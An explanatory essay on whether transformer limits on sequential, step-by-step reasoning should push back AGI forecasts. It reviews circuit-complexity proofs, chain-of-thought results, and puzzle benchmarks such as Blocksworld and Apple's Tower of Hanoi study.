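# Whether architectural limits on iterative reasoning should lengthen AGI forecasts

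## The claim and how it is meant to lengthen a forecast

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI system with human-level general ability. Forecasters disagree about how much ability that takes, but many still publish dates for it. A forecast of when AGI will arrive is called a timeline. A full timeline spreads probability over many years, but people usually quote only its median, the year by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived.

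Many short timelines extrapolate from the steady improvement of language models as companies used more computing power to train them. Some researchers object that the design of these models keeps them from sustaining reasoning in which each step depends on the last. On this view, AGI requires a different design, so timelines should be longer. The strength of the objection depends on exactly what the models cannot do, and the researchers who raise it have different limits in mind.

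### How a language model produces text

Nearly all large language models today are transformers, a neural network design from 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and sends the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates each token's list using the lists of the tokens before it. After the top layer, the model converts the last token's list into a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. A single trip through the stack is called a forward pass and produces one token. The software adds that token to the text and runs the stack again for the next one.

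Within a layer, the model can process all the positions of a prompt at the same time, which is why transformers suit modern chips. But the layers have to run in order, because each needs the output of the one below. The depth of a computation is the number of stages that must run one after another. In one forward pass, the number of layers sets the depth, which is the same for hard and easy questions.

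The model can get around this by writing down intermediate results. Each written result becomes part of the input to every later pass, so a later pass can start where an earlier one stopped. Researchers call a series of such written steps a chain of thought.

### A run of swaps

Iterative reasoning is reasoning in which each step needs the result of the step before. Some authors call it sequential or serial reasoning. For example, suppose five objects are in a row, A B C D E, and the instructions are to swap the first and third, then the third and fifth, then the second and third. The row becomes C B A D E, then C B E D A, then C E B D A. Nobody can carry out the last swap directly without knowing which objects are in the second and third places after the previous one.

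In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained transformers on puzzles like this one. They chose these puzzles because many other tasks that involve tracking a changing situation, such as evaluating a logical expression, can be rewritten as shuffles of five or more objects.

The puzzle can be solved in fewer sequential steps than it has shuffles, though. A solver can merge neighboring shuffles in pairs, all at once, then merge the results in pairs, and so on until one shuffle remains. Eight shuffles take three rounds this way, and a thousand take ten. When Li and colleagues looked inside their models, they found this pairwise method, in some models with an extra shortcut based on whether the total number of swaps is odd or even. They found no sign of step-by-step simulation. The number of rounds still grows with the length of the problem, so a fixed number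 of layers is eventually too few, but only for problems much longer than a count of the steps would suggest.

Other problems seem impossible to speed up this way. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill in many blanks independently, so more processors would speed up the work. In a hard one, the blanks depend on each other, so extra processors would sit idle.

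### Three versions of the claim

The *depth version* holds that one forward pass has too few layers for a long dependent computation. Liu and colleagues defend it with results from complexity theory, but they note that the limit concerns the worst case. In practice, a parallel method may handle most instances, and an approximate answer may be good enough. They also distinguish an architecture from a model in use. A transformer that writes a chain of thought takes more serial steps than it has layers, so the limit on a single pass no longer applies to it.

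The depth version alone is therefore a weak reason to doubt systems that reason in writing, though it still matters for any reasoning a model doesn't write down. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) recasts the shuffling puzzle as computer code in which print statements reveal the state along the way. Transformers failed at this task, while some recurrent networks, which carry a running state from one token to the next, did well.

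In the *error version* of the claim, written chains supply the missing depth, but mistakes accumulate along them. With a 5% chance of failure at each step, a chain of 15 steps comes out right about 46% of the time, and a chain of 100 steps less than 1% of the time. The same arithmetic can also support optimism, because if the failure rate falls to 0.5%, a chain of 150 steps does about as well as the 15-step chain did at 5%. Both calculations assume that errors are independent and never corrected.

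People make mistakes too, but over a month of work they find most of them, so the version of the argument to worry about is the one about uncaught errors. In *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3*, Rafael Harth (2025) describes asking several models for seven numbers, on cards in a circle, such that four adjacent cards each sit between two equal numbers and the other three do not. (One answer is 0-1-0-1-0-1-2.) In April 2023 GPT-4 guessed immediately and got it wrong. After an update that June it wrote out its reasoning but usually still failed, since one bad step ruins everything after it. The later models from DeepSeek and OpenAI checked their conclusions and went back to try again. One puzzle with a try or two per model is only an anecdote, but it shows why the argument about errors now depends more on self-correction than on the length of the reasoning chain.

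In the *concept version* of the claim, models can follow steps but cannot build new concepts and keep them. Harth's example of a concept is dietary fibre, which groups many different molecules under one label and makes nutrition easier to think about. A commenter on Harth's essay makes the same point with arithmetic. Multiplication builds on addition, the distributive law builds on both, and modular arithmetic came later. Language models can handle all of these, but people developed them over a long time and gave them to the models finished. The commenter doubts that a language model could have developed them from nothing.

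Keeping a concept is a different problem than forming one. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and ordinary use doesn't change them. Anything the model works out during a task exists only in the text it is processing and the activations computed from that text. A harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and repeated attempts, can save notes for later, but it is debatable whether notes amount to learning. Researchers use the term "continual learning" for something stronger, a lasting change in what a system knows or can do that comes from experience after its main training. Harth treats the frozen weights as something of a detail. He thinks the deeper problem is coming up with useful concepts at all where feedback is scarce.

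### The dispute of 2024

On 4 June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, published a book-length essay, *Situational Awareness*. In its opening chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he called it "strikingly plausible" that models would do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. He extrapolated from two trends. Computing power for training had grown by about half an order of magnitude (roughly threefold) a year, and better algorithms had added about as much again. He expected the two together to multiply effective computing power by about 100,000 over the four years after GPT-4. That would match the jump from GPT-2, which he likened to a preschooler, to GPT-4, which he likened to a smart high-school student. He admitted the error bars were large. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, replied that the assumptions needed far more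 scrutiny.

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, took the opposite view that same month in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. He agreed that scaling would keep bringing improvements but denied that it would lead to AGI. He said a language model stores a vast number of small solution programs and fetches the one that fits, but does not put together a new program for a problem unlike any it has seen.

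His evidence was ARC, a set of grid puzzles he had designed so that memorised answers would not help. He said average people scored about 85%. The leading approach based on a language model reached about 35% after training on millions of generated puzzles, but only by retraining the model for each test item during the test. Without that retraining, it scored 1 or 2%.

Chollet's complaint had little to do with long chains of reasoning, since ARC puzzles are short and he stressed that they do not take much thought. It comes closest to the concept version, and evidence that models can now carry out longer procedures would only partly answer it. He said he would change his mind if he saw a critical mass of cases in which a model adapts on the fly to a task that is truly new to it.

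### The argument as premises

*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (2024), an essay from the same month, set these two positions side by side and asked whether the limit was real, whether scale would remove it and whether tools would. Written out in full, the argument for a longer timeline needs a little more than that:

1. Today's language models have a real limit on iterative reasoning.
2. AGI needs what the limit blocks.
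3. Larger models, better training and better harnesses will not remove it.
4. A method that does remove it will take a long time to find.

Therefore AGI will arrive later than the trend lines suggest. All four premises have to hold, and each has its doubters.

*General Reasoning in LLMs*, a later introduction to the series that began with the "Crux" essay, reports that its author no longer sees any fundamental architectural barrier between language models and AGI. If that is right, no fundamental architectural limit will stop the trend.

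Someone can also accept the limit but doubt that it matters. When Patel pressed him, Chollet conceded that memorisation could automate almost anything in a setting that does not change, and potentially many existing jobs, though he would not call the result intelligence. A forecaster who defines AGI by the work it can take over might still call it AGI, and would then have no reason to lengthen the forecast to allow for the missing ability.

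Aschenbrenner rejected the third premise. He estimated in 2024 that GPT-4 could reason coherently for only hundreds of tokens, the equivalent of a few minutes of human thought, whereas months of work would take millions. *From GPT-4 to AGI* suggests that modest changes might close this gap. A small amount of reinforcement learning (training by reward) might teach a model to plan, check its work and search among possible solutions. When Patel raised a similar idea, Chollet replied that the ability to adapt "is everything", not a mere technical detail.

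Many specialists agree with part of Chollet's argument. *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, a forum post, cites a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which surveyed 475 AI experts. Of the respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. This supports the claim that scale alone will not produce AGI, but it doesn't show whether adding something to a scaled-up model would, or how long that addition would take to find.

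The fourth premise gets the least attention, though the argument depends heavily on it. In the thread under Harth's essay, several readers agreed with him about what the models lack but rejected his timeline. They argued that companies will put money and people into fixing a bottleneck once they identify it, and saw no reason this one should take a decade. A commenter on *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* went further and expected current models to automate the search for better algorithms and so find the transformer's successor. In that case, the limit could be real, essential and impossible to remove by scaling, yet barely delay AGI.

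Doubts about each premise also compound. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives each of the four premises a 70% chance of holding if the ones before it hold. The chance that all four hold is then about 24%. If a missing method would delay AGI by ten years, the average arrival date moves back by about 2.4 years, and roughly three-quarters of the probability stays on the original dates.

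The size of the shift also depends on the forecast it starts from. Aschenbrenner's trend already assumes a steady supply of new algorithms, discovered despite obstacles that looked insurmountable at the time. A forecaster who expects such discoveries has already included some of the delay, and adding all of it again would count that part twice. Another commenter on the "Crux" essay argued that a missing ingredient mostly makes timelines more uncertain rather than longer, because a smaller system that had the ingredient might become powerful sooner than the trend lines predict.

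### What counts as human-level

Definitions of AGI differ most in ways that affect the second premise. *General Reasoning in LLMs* defines AGI as a system that does the large majority of cognitive tasks as well as a large majority of people. Aschenbrenner means a system that could fully do the job of an AI researcher or engineer. Chollet defines general intelligence as the ability to master any problem quickly from very little data, regardless of how many skills a system already has. Harth requires AI to outdo what a smart person can figure out in ten years, rather than ten minutes.

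A limit on iterative reasoning matters more under more demanding definitions of AGI, because it blocks only a minority of tasks. Harth calls sequential reasoning "a hard requirement for AGI", but he also thinks that a surprising number of questions can be answered with a single good guess and that the rest form a fairly small class. A system that failed on that whole class could still pass a test that requires doing most tasks as well as most people, but not one that requires ten years of original thought. Aschenbrenner's definition names only one occupation, but it is also demanding in this respect, because long chains of dependent steps and new concepts are hardest to avoid in research.

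## Proofs about what a transformer can compute

Nearly all the proofs concern the depth version of the claim. They come from circuit complexity, the part of computer science that studies how much of a calculation can be done in parallel rather than one step at a time.

### Circuits and the class TC0

A circuit, in this sense, is a network of simple gates that takes bits as input. Each gate turns the bits it receives into one new bit, and the last gate outputs the answer. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time, so on unlimited hardware the depth determines the running time.

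A circuit takes inputs of only one length, so theorists study families of circuits, one for each length n, and ask how size and depth grow with n. In the class TC0, size may grow no faster than some fixed power of n, and depth must stay constant. The circuits may use threshold gates, which take any number of bits and check whether at least k of them are 1.

This class is broader than it sounds. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) lists multiplication, division, sorting and adding n numbers among the problems in it.

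A forward pass is also wide and shallow, and Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that whatever a transformer can compute in one pass lies in TC0. They assumed a fixed number of layers and "log precision", meaning that each number is stored in roughly log n bits when the input has n tokens. A number that size can identify any position in the input but can't encode the whole input. Under these assumptions, a constant-depth circuit can compute each layer, so a circuit for the whole fixed set of layers also has constant depth. Theorists have since varied the assumptions considerably, and *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) places essentially all the known results for transformers without a chain of thought inside TC0 as well.

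So a single pass cannot solve every system of linear equations or every planning problem, provided TC0 is smaller than the classes those problems belong to. Most complexity theorists believe it is, but nobody has proved it.

Merrill and Sabharwal caution that the negative results concern exact solutions and apply only to inputs that are "large enough", but they do not say how large. They also exclude any model that reads its own earlier output, so the results do not cover chain of thought.

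They speculated that the parallelism that makes training at scale possible also causes the limit. Transformers can learn from enormous amounts of text because they process positions in parallel, and any other design that parallelises as well would have a similar limit. If that is right, a successor without the limit will probably be slower to train, which is a modest reason to think a replacement would take longer to arrive.

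### A thousand swaps

The standard example of a problem that seems to lie just outside TC0 is the five-object swapping puzzle, which transformers can learn to solve by merging shuffles in pairs. With a fourth swap added to the earlier example, the row A B C D E has places 1 and 3 swapped, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 3, then 4 and 5.

Two people can work on this at once. One merges the first two swaps into a single shuffle, which fills the five places from old places 3, 2, 5, 4 and 1. The other merges the last two into a shuffle that draws on places 1, 3, 2, 5 and 4, without knowing where the first two swaps left the objects. Merging the two shuffles in a second round gives 3, 5, 2, 1, 4, so the row ends as C E B A D, the same result as doing the four swaps one at a time. In general, n swaps take about log2(n) rounds, so a thousand swaps take about ten.

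Shortcuts reduce the task to constant depth when there are only four objects, but nobody has found one for five. He and colleagues explain that a constant-depth solution for five exists only if TC0 equals NC1, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve in about log n depth. Most theorists think the two classes differ. If they do, any transformer with a fixed number of layers will fail on five objects once the list of swaps is long enough.

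It may have to be very long. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, showed that 4 × log2(n) + 5 layers are enough for n swaps, with the logarithm rounded up. A thousand swaps therefore need no more than 45 layers. A model with 32 layers, the depth of some small open models, can in principle handle 64 swaps, and one with 80 layers about 260,000. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000, which is what the formula yields without the rounding.)

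The formula holds for every yes-or-no problem that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can solve by reading the input once. Computer scientists call this class of problems the regular languages. The swap puzzle belongs to it because five objects have only 120 possible orders.

Merrill and Sabharwal also checked whether transformers learn such solutions in training. They trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences of five-object shuffles and recorded how far into a sequence each model stayed at least 95% accurate. Based on the best run at each depth, doubling that distance took about five more layers, close to the four in the formula.

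Making the models wider instead barely helped. At six layers, each doubling of the width let the models handle about seven more shuffles. If that trend continued, reaching 1,000 shuffles would take a width of around 2^145, so on this kind of problem scaling up is of little use unless it adds layers.

Letting the depth grow with the input length removes the limit for these problems. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that repeating one fixed block of layers about log2(n) times is enough to recognise regular languages on inputs of any length n. A similar design can decide whether a path joins two points in a network. Researchers have built such looped models. At that depth, they could still not solve general systems of linear equations, again assuming the usual conjectures hold.

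### What written steps add

A chain of thought is another way to add depth. In the swap puzzle, the model can write the new order of the objects after each swap, so each pass only has to carry out one swap.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that the computational power a transformer gains from chain of thought depends on how many steps it writes. Zhiyuan Li, Hong Liu, Denny Zhou and Tengyu Ma reached a related result in 2024. Yuan, Sun and colleagues summarise it in *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) as showing that a constant-depth transformer that writes T steps can simulate any circuit with T gates. The table combines these findings with later refinements.

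| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can then compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About n | Every regular language, including the swap puzzle |
| Some fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |
| No limit | Anything a computer can compute |

"Polynomial time" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length, the usual theoretical standard for solving a problem efficiently. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) credits the exact match in that row to Merrill and Sabharwal. The typical proof constructs a transformer that imitates a simple computer. The tokens it writes record the computer's state and memory, and each further stretch of tokens carries out one more operation.

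This confirms that the depth version fails in principle for systems that write out their reasoning, but it doesn't show that those systems are close to general intelligence. Some very simple machines can also compute anything a computer can, given enough time and memory, and nobody considers them close to it. The theorems establish that suitable weights exist for each problem, but *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* leaves open whether training would find them.

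### How long the chain has to be

Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* that for several basic problems, the chain of thought must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input. The simplest is parity, deciding whether a string of bits contains an even number of 1s.

Their proof uses a simplified transformer with "hard attention", in which each attention head (the part of a layer that fetches information from elsewhere in the text) reads only the position that scores highest. A fraction of the input bits can be fixed so that the heads read them instead of most of the free bits, and each calculation then depends on only a few free bits. If the chain is short, fixing those few as well determines every token in it, and therefore the answer, while many input bits remain free. But flipping any one of the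 remaining bits changes the parity, so the answer would be wrong for some inputs, and a short chain cannot work.

The same method gives proportional lower bounds for multiplication, for finding the median of a list and for finding paths through a network. The multiplication algorithm taught in school takes a number of steps proportional to the square of the number of digits, but one based on the Fourier transform comes within a logarithmic factor of the lower bound.

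In experiments on parity, small transformers still succeeded when the chain of thought contained only about every third step, but they failed when it contained far fewer steps. Chains of meaningless dots helped far less than real steps, even when the dots outnumbered the input bits.

This is fairly encouraging for a forecast, since a chain that grows in proportion to the problem is feasible. Amiri and colleagues note that some models have already written millions of tokens on a single task. The bounds do suggest that models can't be trained to compress long reasoning into a handful of tokens. Even this is uncertain, because the proofs cover only worst cases and hard attention, and Amiri and colleagues leave open whether a more realistic model of attention would permit shorter chains that could be learned in training.

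### A bound with numbers in it

Few of these theorems give the input length at which a model must fail. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) is an exception, and its proof relies on no unproved conjecture.

Their task is a series of lookups through L tables, where the entry read in each table determines which entry to read in the next. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) had already shown that a single transformer layer cannot do two lookups in a row if the tables are large enough. Their example was finding someone's grandparent in a family tree, which means looking up a parent and then the parent's parent.

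Chen, Peng and Wu's version for L layers puts the tables in the prompt in the reverse of the order in which the model must use them. Each position can see only what comes before it, so the positions that hold the last table to be used can't see the information that determines which entry to look up. The proof treats the positions as players who pass each other short messages. It shows that many different versions of that table would lead to the same messages, so the model can't distinguish between them.

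They proved that a transformer with L layers fails at this task if

H · d · p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)),

where H is the number of attention heads in a layer, d is how many numbers each head works with, p is how many bits each number has and n is the length of the prompt. For two layers, the exponent is 1/256. With a million tokens, the right-hand side comes to about 1.06. Since H, d and p are whole numbers, the bound would apply only to a model with one head that handles one number of one bit.

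Suppose instead that a two-layer model has 32 heads, each working with 128 numbers of 16 bits. The product is 65,536, so the bound would start to apply only when the number of tokens in the prompt has more than 1,200 digits. Each added layer raises that threshold, because it shrinks the exponent by a factor of 16. The theorem also holds only up to about log log n layers, which is roughly four for a million tokens, ignoring constants, and deployed models have dozens.

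The proof matters to theorists because it shows, without relying on unproven conjectures, that one more layer can make a hard task easy and that a single layer can do the same task if it writes out L steps. But it implies nothing about the models companies now sell, and citing it in a forecast as though it did would be a mistake.

### Taking the chain away

The results on written steps concern what some transformer could do. He and colleagues looked for limits that apply to every transformer, however it was trained, once the content of its chain of thought is removed. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that a constant-depth, polynomial-size circuit can reach on it. A model that answers in one pass, or any fixed number of passes, is equivalent to such a circuit, so it cannot beat the ceiling.

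The main test is the five-object puzzle, limited to shuffles made of an even number of swaps. There are 60 possible final orders, so a random guess is right 1.67% of the time. If TC0 and NC1 differ, a constant-depth circuit can do almost no better than that on long random sequences. Replacing a model's chain of thought with filler would therefore reduce the model to guessing. No shallow computation could write a useful chain, even approximately, because its tokens have to build on each other.

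He and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch and got close to the predicted numbers. With their chains, the models got every sequence of up to 128 shuffles right. When filler, random tokens or a template replaced the chain, they scored between 1.5% and 1.9%. Other models, trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer, scored 71% to 80% with their chains and 1.4% to 1.9% without them.

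These erasure tests are weaker evidence than they look. The models' accuracy also fell to chance on puzzles that a constant-depth circuit can solve perfectly, such as addition modulo 60. A model that has learned to get its answer from a chain will fail without it, whether or not the problem needed one.

The models trained without a chain from the start are more informative. They solved addition modulo 60 at 128 steps but could follow the five-object puzzle for only about 8 shuffles with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. The depth version predicts this pattern, though these models are far smaller than commercial ones.

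Nobody knows the ceiling on mathematics benchmarks. Replacing the chain of thought with filler lowered the scores of four open reasoning models by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. It lowered the score of the largest, Qwen3-32B, by 82 points on the 2024 problems of AIME, a harder contest. Without a chain, the models still solved 13% to 33% of MATH-500, and the largest solved the most. Scale seems to let a model do more in one pass, but in this small sample the share of problems that needed the chain stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest.

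The result that fits worst with the depth version comes from He and colleagues, who put the five-object puzzle into words as a series of rotations of an object with 60 possible orientations. The prompt included a table showing the effect of every rotation. With its full chain, Qwen3-32B got 62% right after four rotations and 29% after eight. Beyond eight, no model they tried scored above 7.5%. A lack of depth cannot explain this, because the chain supplies all the depth the puzzle needs. The models had a procedure that works at any length but failed to carry it out, as the error version predicts. These are modest open models, though, and He and colleagues didn't test the leading commercial ones.

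### Procedures that outlast their training

A procedure that works for 30 steps may fail at 60. Success on problems longer than any seen in training is called "length generalisation". *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a transformer can learn chains of thought that achieve it.

Kraus and colleagues worked with C-RASP, a small formal language for describing procedures based on counting. Earlier researchers had proved that, under an idealised form of training, a transformer that learns a C-RASP procedure on short inputs will also apply it correctly to longer ones. In experiments, transformers have tended to fail at greater lengths on tasks outside C-RASP. Kraus and colleagues proved that if the vocabulary is fixed, chains of thought written in C-RASP solve only problems in TC0.

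Chain of thought gives a transformer extra power in theory, but a model trained on short examples may not keep that power on long ones. Under the idealised account of training, the model will always fail on a problem outside TC0 if the inputs are long enough compared with its training examples.

Suppose a model solving the swap puzzle notes after each swap which object is now in each of the two places involved. After a few hundred swaps, the chain contains many entries for place 3, and the model must find the most recent one. It must also copy information from arbitrary points in a long text. Transformers trained on short chains do both badly on longer ones.

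Kraus and colleagues proposed two changes to how the model writes its notes. Each place gets its own label, called a signpost token, and the model records changes instead of contents, for example "place 3, from C to A". The model can then work out what a place holds by counting entries instead of finding the latest one. If the starting contents count as arrivals, the object now in place 3 is the one that has arrived there one more time than it has left. They proved that with these two changes, and a supply of labels that grows with the problem, a transformer can learn to simulate any computer at any length. The notes grow only in proportion to the computer's running time.

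Real vocabularies are finite, but so is a model's context window, and labels for half the positions in that window would be enough.

In experiments by Kraus and colleagues, six-layer transformers trained on sequences of up to 30 items solved parity at twice that length when they logged changes, but failed with an ordinary chain. On the five-object puzzle, models using only signposts reached about 1.7 times the training length, and adding the change log took them further. These are best-case results, because the researchers reported the top three runs and chose them partly by their results on longer problems.

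They also gave three existing open models prompts with worked examples that used ordinary numbers as markers. This required no retraining and generally improved accuracy on both tasks tested, the five-object puzzle and the evaluation of logical formulas, especially on longer sequences.

A forecaster could read this work as support for the claim, because it gives a theoretical reason why chains degrade as they get longer. But I think the remedy matters more. It is a better way of taking notes, which a company could add to its training data without replacing the transformer. A harness could go further and keep the current state in a program's variables. However, Kraus and colleagues admit that real problems don't come with an obvious list of places and contents to log.

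### What training finds and what a forecast needs

TC0 is only an upper bound on what a transformer can compute in one pass, and training often produces models that can do much less. Parity is in TC0, yet transformers have trouble learning it on long inputs without a chain of thought. Amiri and colleagues explain this with a 2024 result by Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin. Because every bit affects the answer, the weights that compute parity on long inputs lie in a very narrow region, where a slight change breaks the computation, and training rarely ends there. The region is much wider when the model uses a chain of thought.

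The theory is easy to overinterpret. Yuan and colleagues say a fixed-depth transformer cannot compute multi-digit addition, but Amiri and colleagues point out that it can. Yuan and colleagues also cite a best score of 29.2% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, as a sign that this kind of reasoning is intrinsically difficult, but newer models have scored far higher.

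Their argument that errors compound exponentially has a subtler problem. It rests on a formula in which the error after k steps is at most a quantity that grows exponentially with k, but the actual error may grow more slowly. The formula also describes numbers passing through a network, whereas a chain of thought turns each intermediate result into a definite token. This rounds off small numerical errors, although it can also lock in a wrong answer.

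The theorems don't establish how many dependent steps real work requires between one written note and the next, or how often models get those steps wrong, and a forecaster would need to know both. For systems that write out their reasoning, I would barely change a timeline because of the TC0 results. They deserve more weight in a forecast that relies on models doing long calculations in a single pass without writing out steps, where they are a reason to expect later dates.

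None of these proofs addresses the concept version, which is about whether a model could have come up with a problem's symbols and rules. Each proof starts from a problem in which these are already defined.

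## Controlled tests with puzzles and long procedures

The proofs don't show how often real models get a step wrong. Puzzles help measure this because a researcher can keep the rules fixed, add steps and have a program check every move. The results matter for a forecast only if the same failures would appear in other long tasks and persist in later models.

### Blocksworld under false names

AI researchers have used Blocksworld as a planning puzzle for decades. Lettered blocks stand in stacks, and the solver must list the moves that turn one arrangement into another, lifting only one uncovered block at a time. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University made it a test for language models and added a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules but changes the words. Picking up a block becomes "attack", and putting it down becomes "succumb".

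In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Karthik Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Kambhampati tested models on 600 problems with three to five blocks. The best ordinary language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the plain version, and no ordinary model solved even 5% of the disguised version. OpenAI's newer o1-preview, trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering, solved 97.8% of the plain problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones.

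Renaming the moves doesn't add more of them, so neither too little depth nor errors accumulating over many steps explains that remaining gap very well. Unfamiliar words may make each step more error-prone, but the gap looks more like a dependence on familiar material, which is close to Chollet's complaint.

The group also gave o1-preview problems with 6 to 20 blocks, which took 20 to 40 moves, and it solved about 24%. Compounding errors alone would not cause such a steep drop. Even if the short plans averaged only four moves, a 97.8% success rate implies about 80% on plans of 40 moves. More blocks also mean more moves to choose from, so plans are harder to find as well as longer. When the researchers posed 100 impossible problems, o1-preview recognised only 27 as impossible and produced a complete but worthless plan for 54.

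Later models do much better. Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp tested three of them in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, using problems from an international planning competition. GPT-5 solved about as many problems as LAMA, a strong conventional planning program. Disguising the names in the problems still lowered every language model's score, though by less than in earlier studies. Anyone who lengthened an AGI timeline in mid-2024 because models scored below 5% on Mystery Blocksworld would have had to reverse most of that change within about a year.

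### Apple's four puzzles

The best-known test of this kind came from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, chose four puzzles that they could enlarge one notch at a time:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves.
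- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers in a row must change sides by sliding or jumping forward, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents share a small boat, and no actor may be near another's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- The fourth puzzle was a version of Blocksworld.

The main comparison paired two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking and DeepSeek-R1, with their counterparts that answer without long reasoning. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens. The non-reasoning models did as well or better on the smallest puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, every model scored about zero.

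Models began to fail the Tower of Hanoi at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. Most models failed River Crossing at three pairs, although the solution has only 11 moves. As puzzles approached the size at which a model failed, the model also began to write less reasoning, despite having plenty of its token allowance left.

Shojaee and colleagues interpret the sudden collapse as a sign of a fundamental limit. But in the Tower of Hanoi, a small, constant error rate per move would produce nearly the same curve, because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its attempts at eight disks. An error rate of about 0.67% per move would produce that result, along with 43% at seven disks and 3% at nine. At 3%, the expected number of successes in 25 attempts is less than one, so the measured success rate would often be zero.

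The positions of the first errors fit a constant error rate less well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. A constant rate would put the first error at about the same point for both sizes, so the larger puzzle seems to have made even the early moves less reliable.

Claude could fail at River Crossing by the fourth move, so this failure needs another explanation. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web and that the models had seen few of them in training. If so, the failure is due more to unfamiliarity than to the length of the reasoning.

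### What the replies settled

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), the quickest reply, is a short comment that credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. Its most clearly correct objection is that the original study counted every attempt at River Crossing with six or more pairs and a three-person boat as a failure, although the puzzle has no solution at those sizes. Apple's revised paper leaves those sizes out. The objection does not affect the finding that the models collapsed at three pairs, where a solution exists.

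Lawsen also argued that the models hit their token limit. At about ten tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes roughly 41,000 tokens, which fits within the limit, but a 13-disk solution takes about 82,000, which exceeds it. However, the models were already failing at eight disks, where the list of moves takes only about 2,600 tokens. In a revised comment, Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that the models choose to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

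Stopping early can't explain most of the failures Apple recorded, because the moves in an unfinished list can all be correct. In Apple's runs with eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255. Apple also tested whether unlucky draws caused the failures by running DeepSeek-R1 with no randomness in its choice of tokens, and the model collapsed at eight disks instead of nine.

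Lawsen's other experiment changed the task to writing a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Lawsen reports that several models did this with "very high accuracy", but gives no counts and acknowledges that there were few trials. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the program is so well known that writing it reveals little about reasoning. They are right, but a forecaster who defines AGI by the work it can do should side with Lawsen, because anyone who needs 32,767 disk moves will let the model write code.

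The Apple paper claims that models did no better when they were given the algorithm. Having the algorithm should have helped if the models' difficulty was in finding a plan, so the result suggests that they fail at carrying the plan out. This is a fair test for the Tower of Hanoi, though the models probably knew the recursive method already, in which case the prompt gave them no new information.

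Failure on the same test with Checker Jumping doesn't show that a model can't follow a known sequence of steps, because the algorithm in that prompt is a search by trial and error. It tries each possible move, continues from there and backs up when it gets stuck. A model following it by hand would have to write out the dead ends too, which could take far more moves than the 24 in the solution with four checkers a side.

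### Reruns with newer models

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with nine puzzles and six models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. As in the Apple study, the models had to write out complete solutions, which a program checked. Each puzzle had five levels of difficulty, and some had a sixth.

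The best models, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, no longer failed at River Crossing as the puzzle grew, while the other four often failed from level 2 onwards. GPT-5 Pro also reached the highest level at Checker Jumping, although every model had failed by the top levels. On the Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 got through level 4. Across all puzzles and levels, GPT-5 Pro succeeded about 80% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%.

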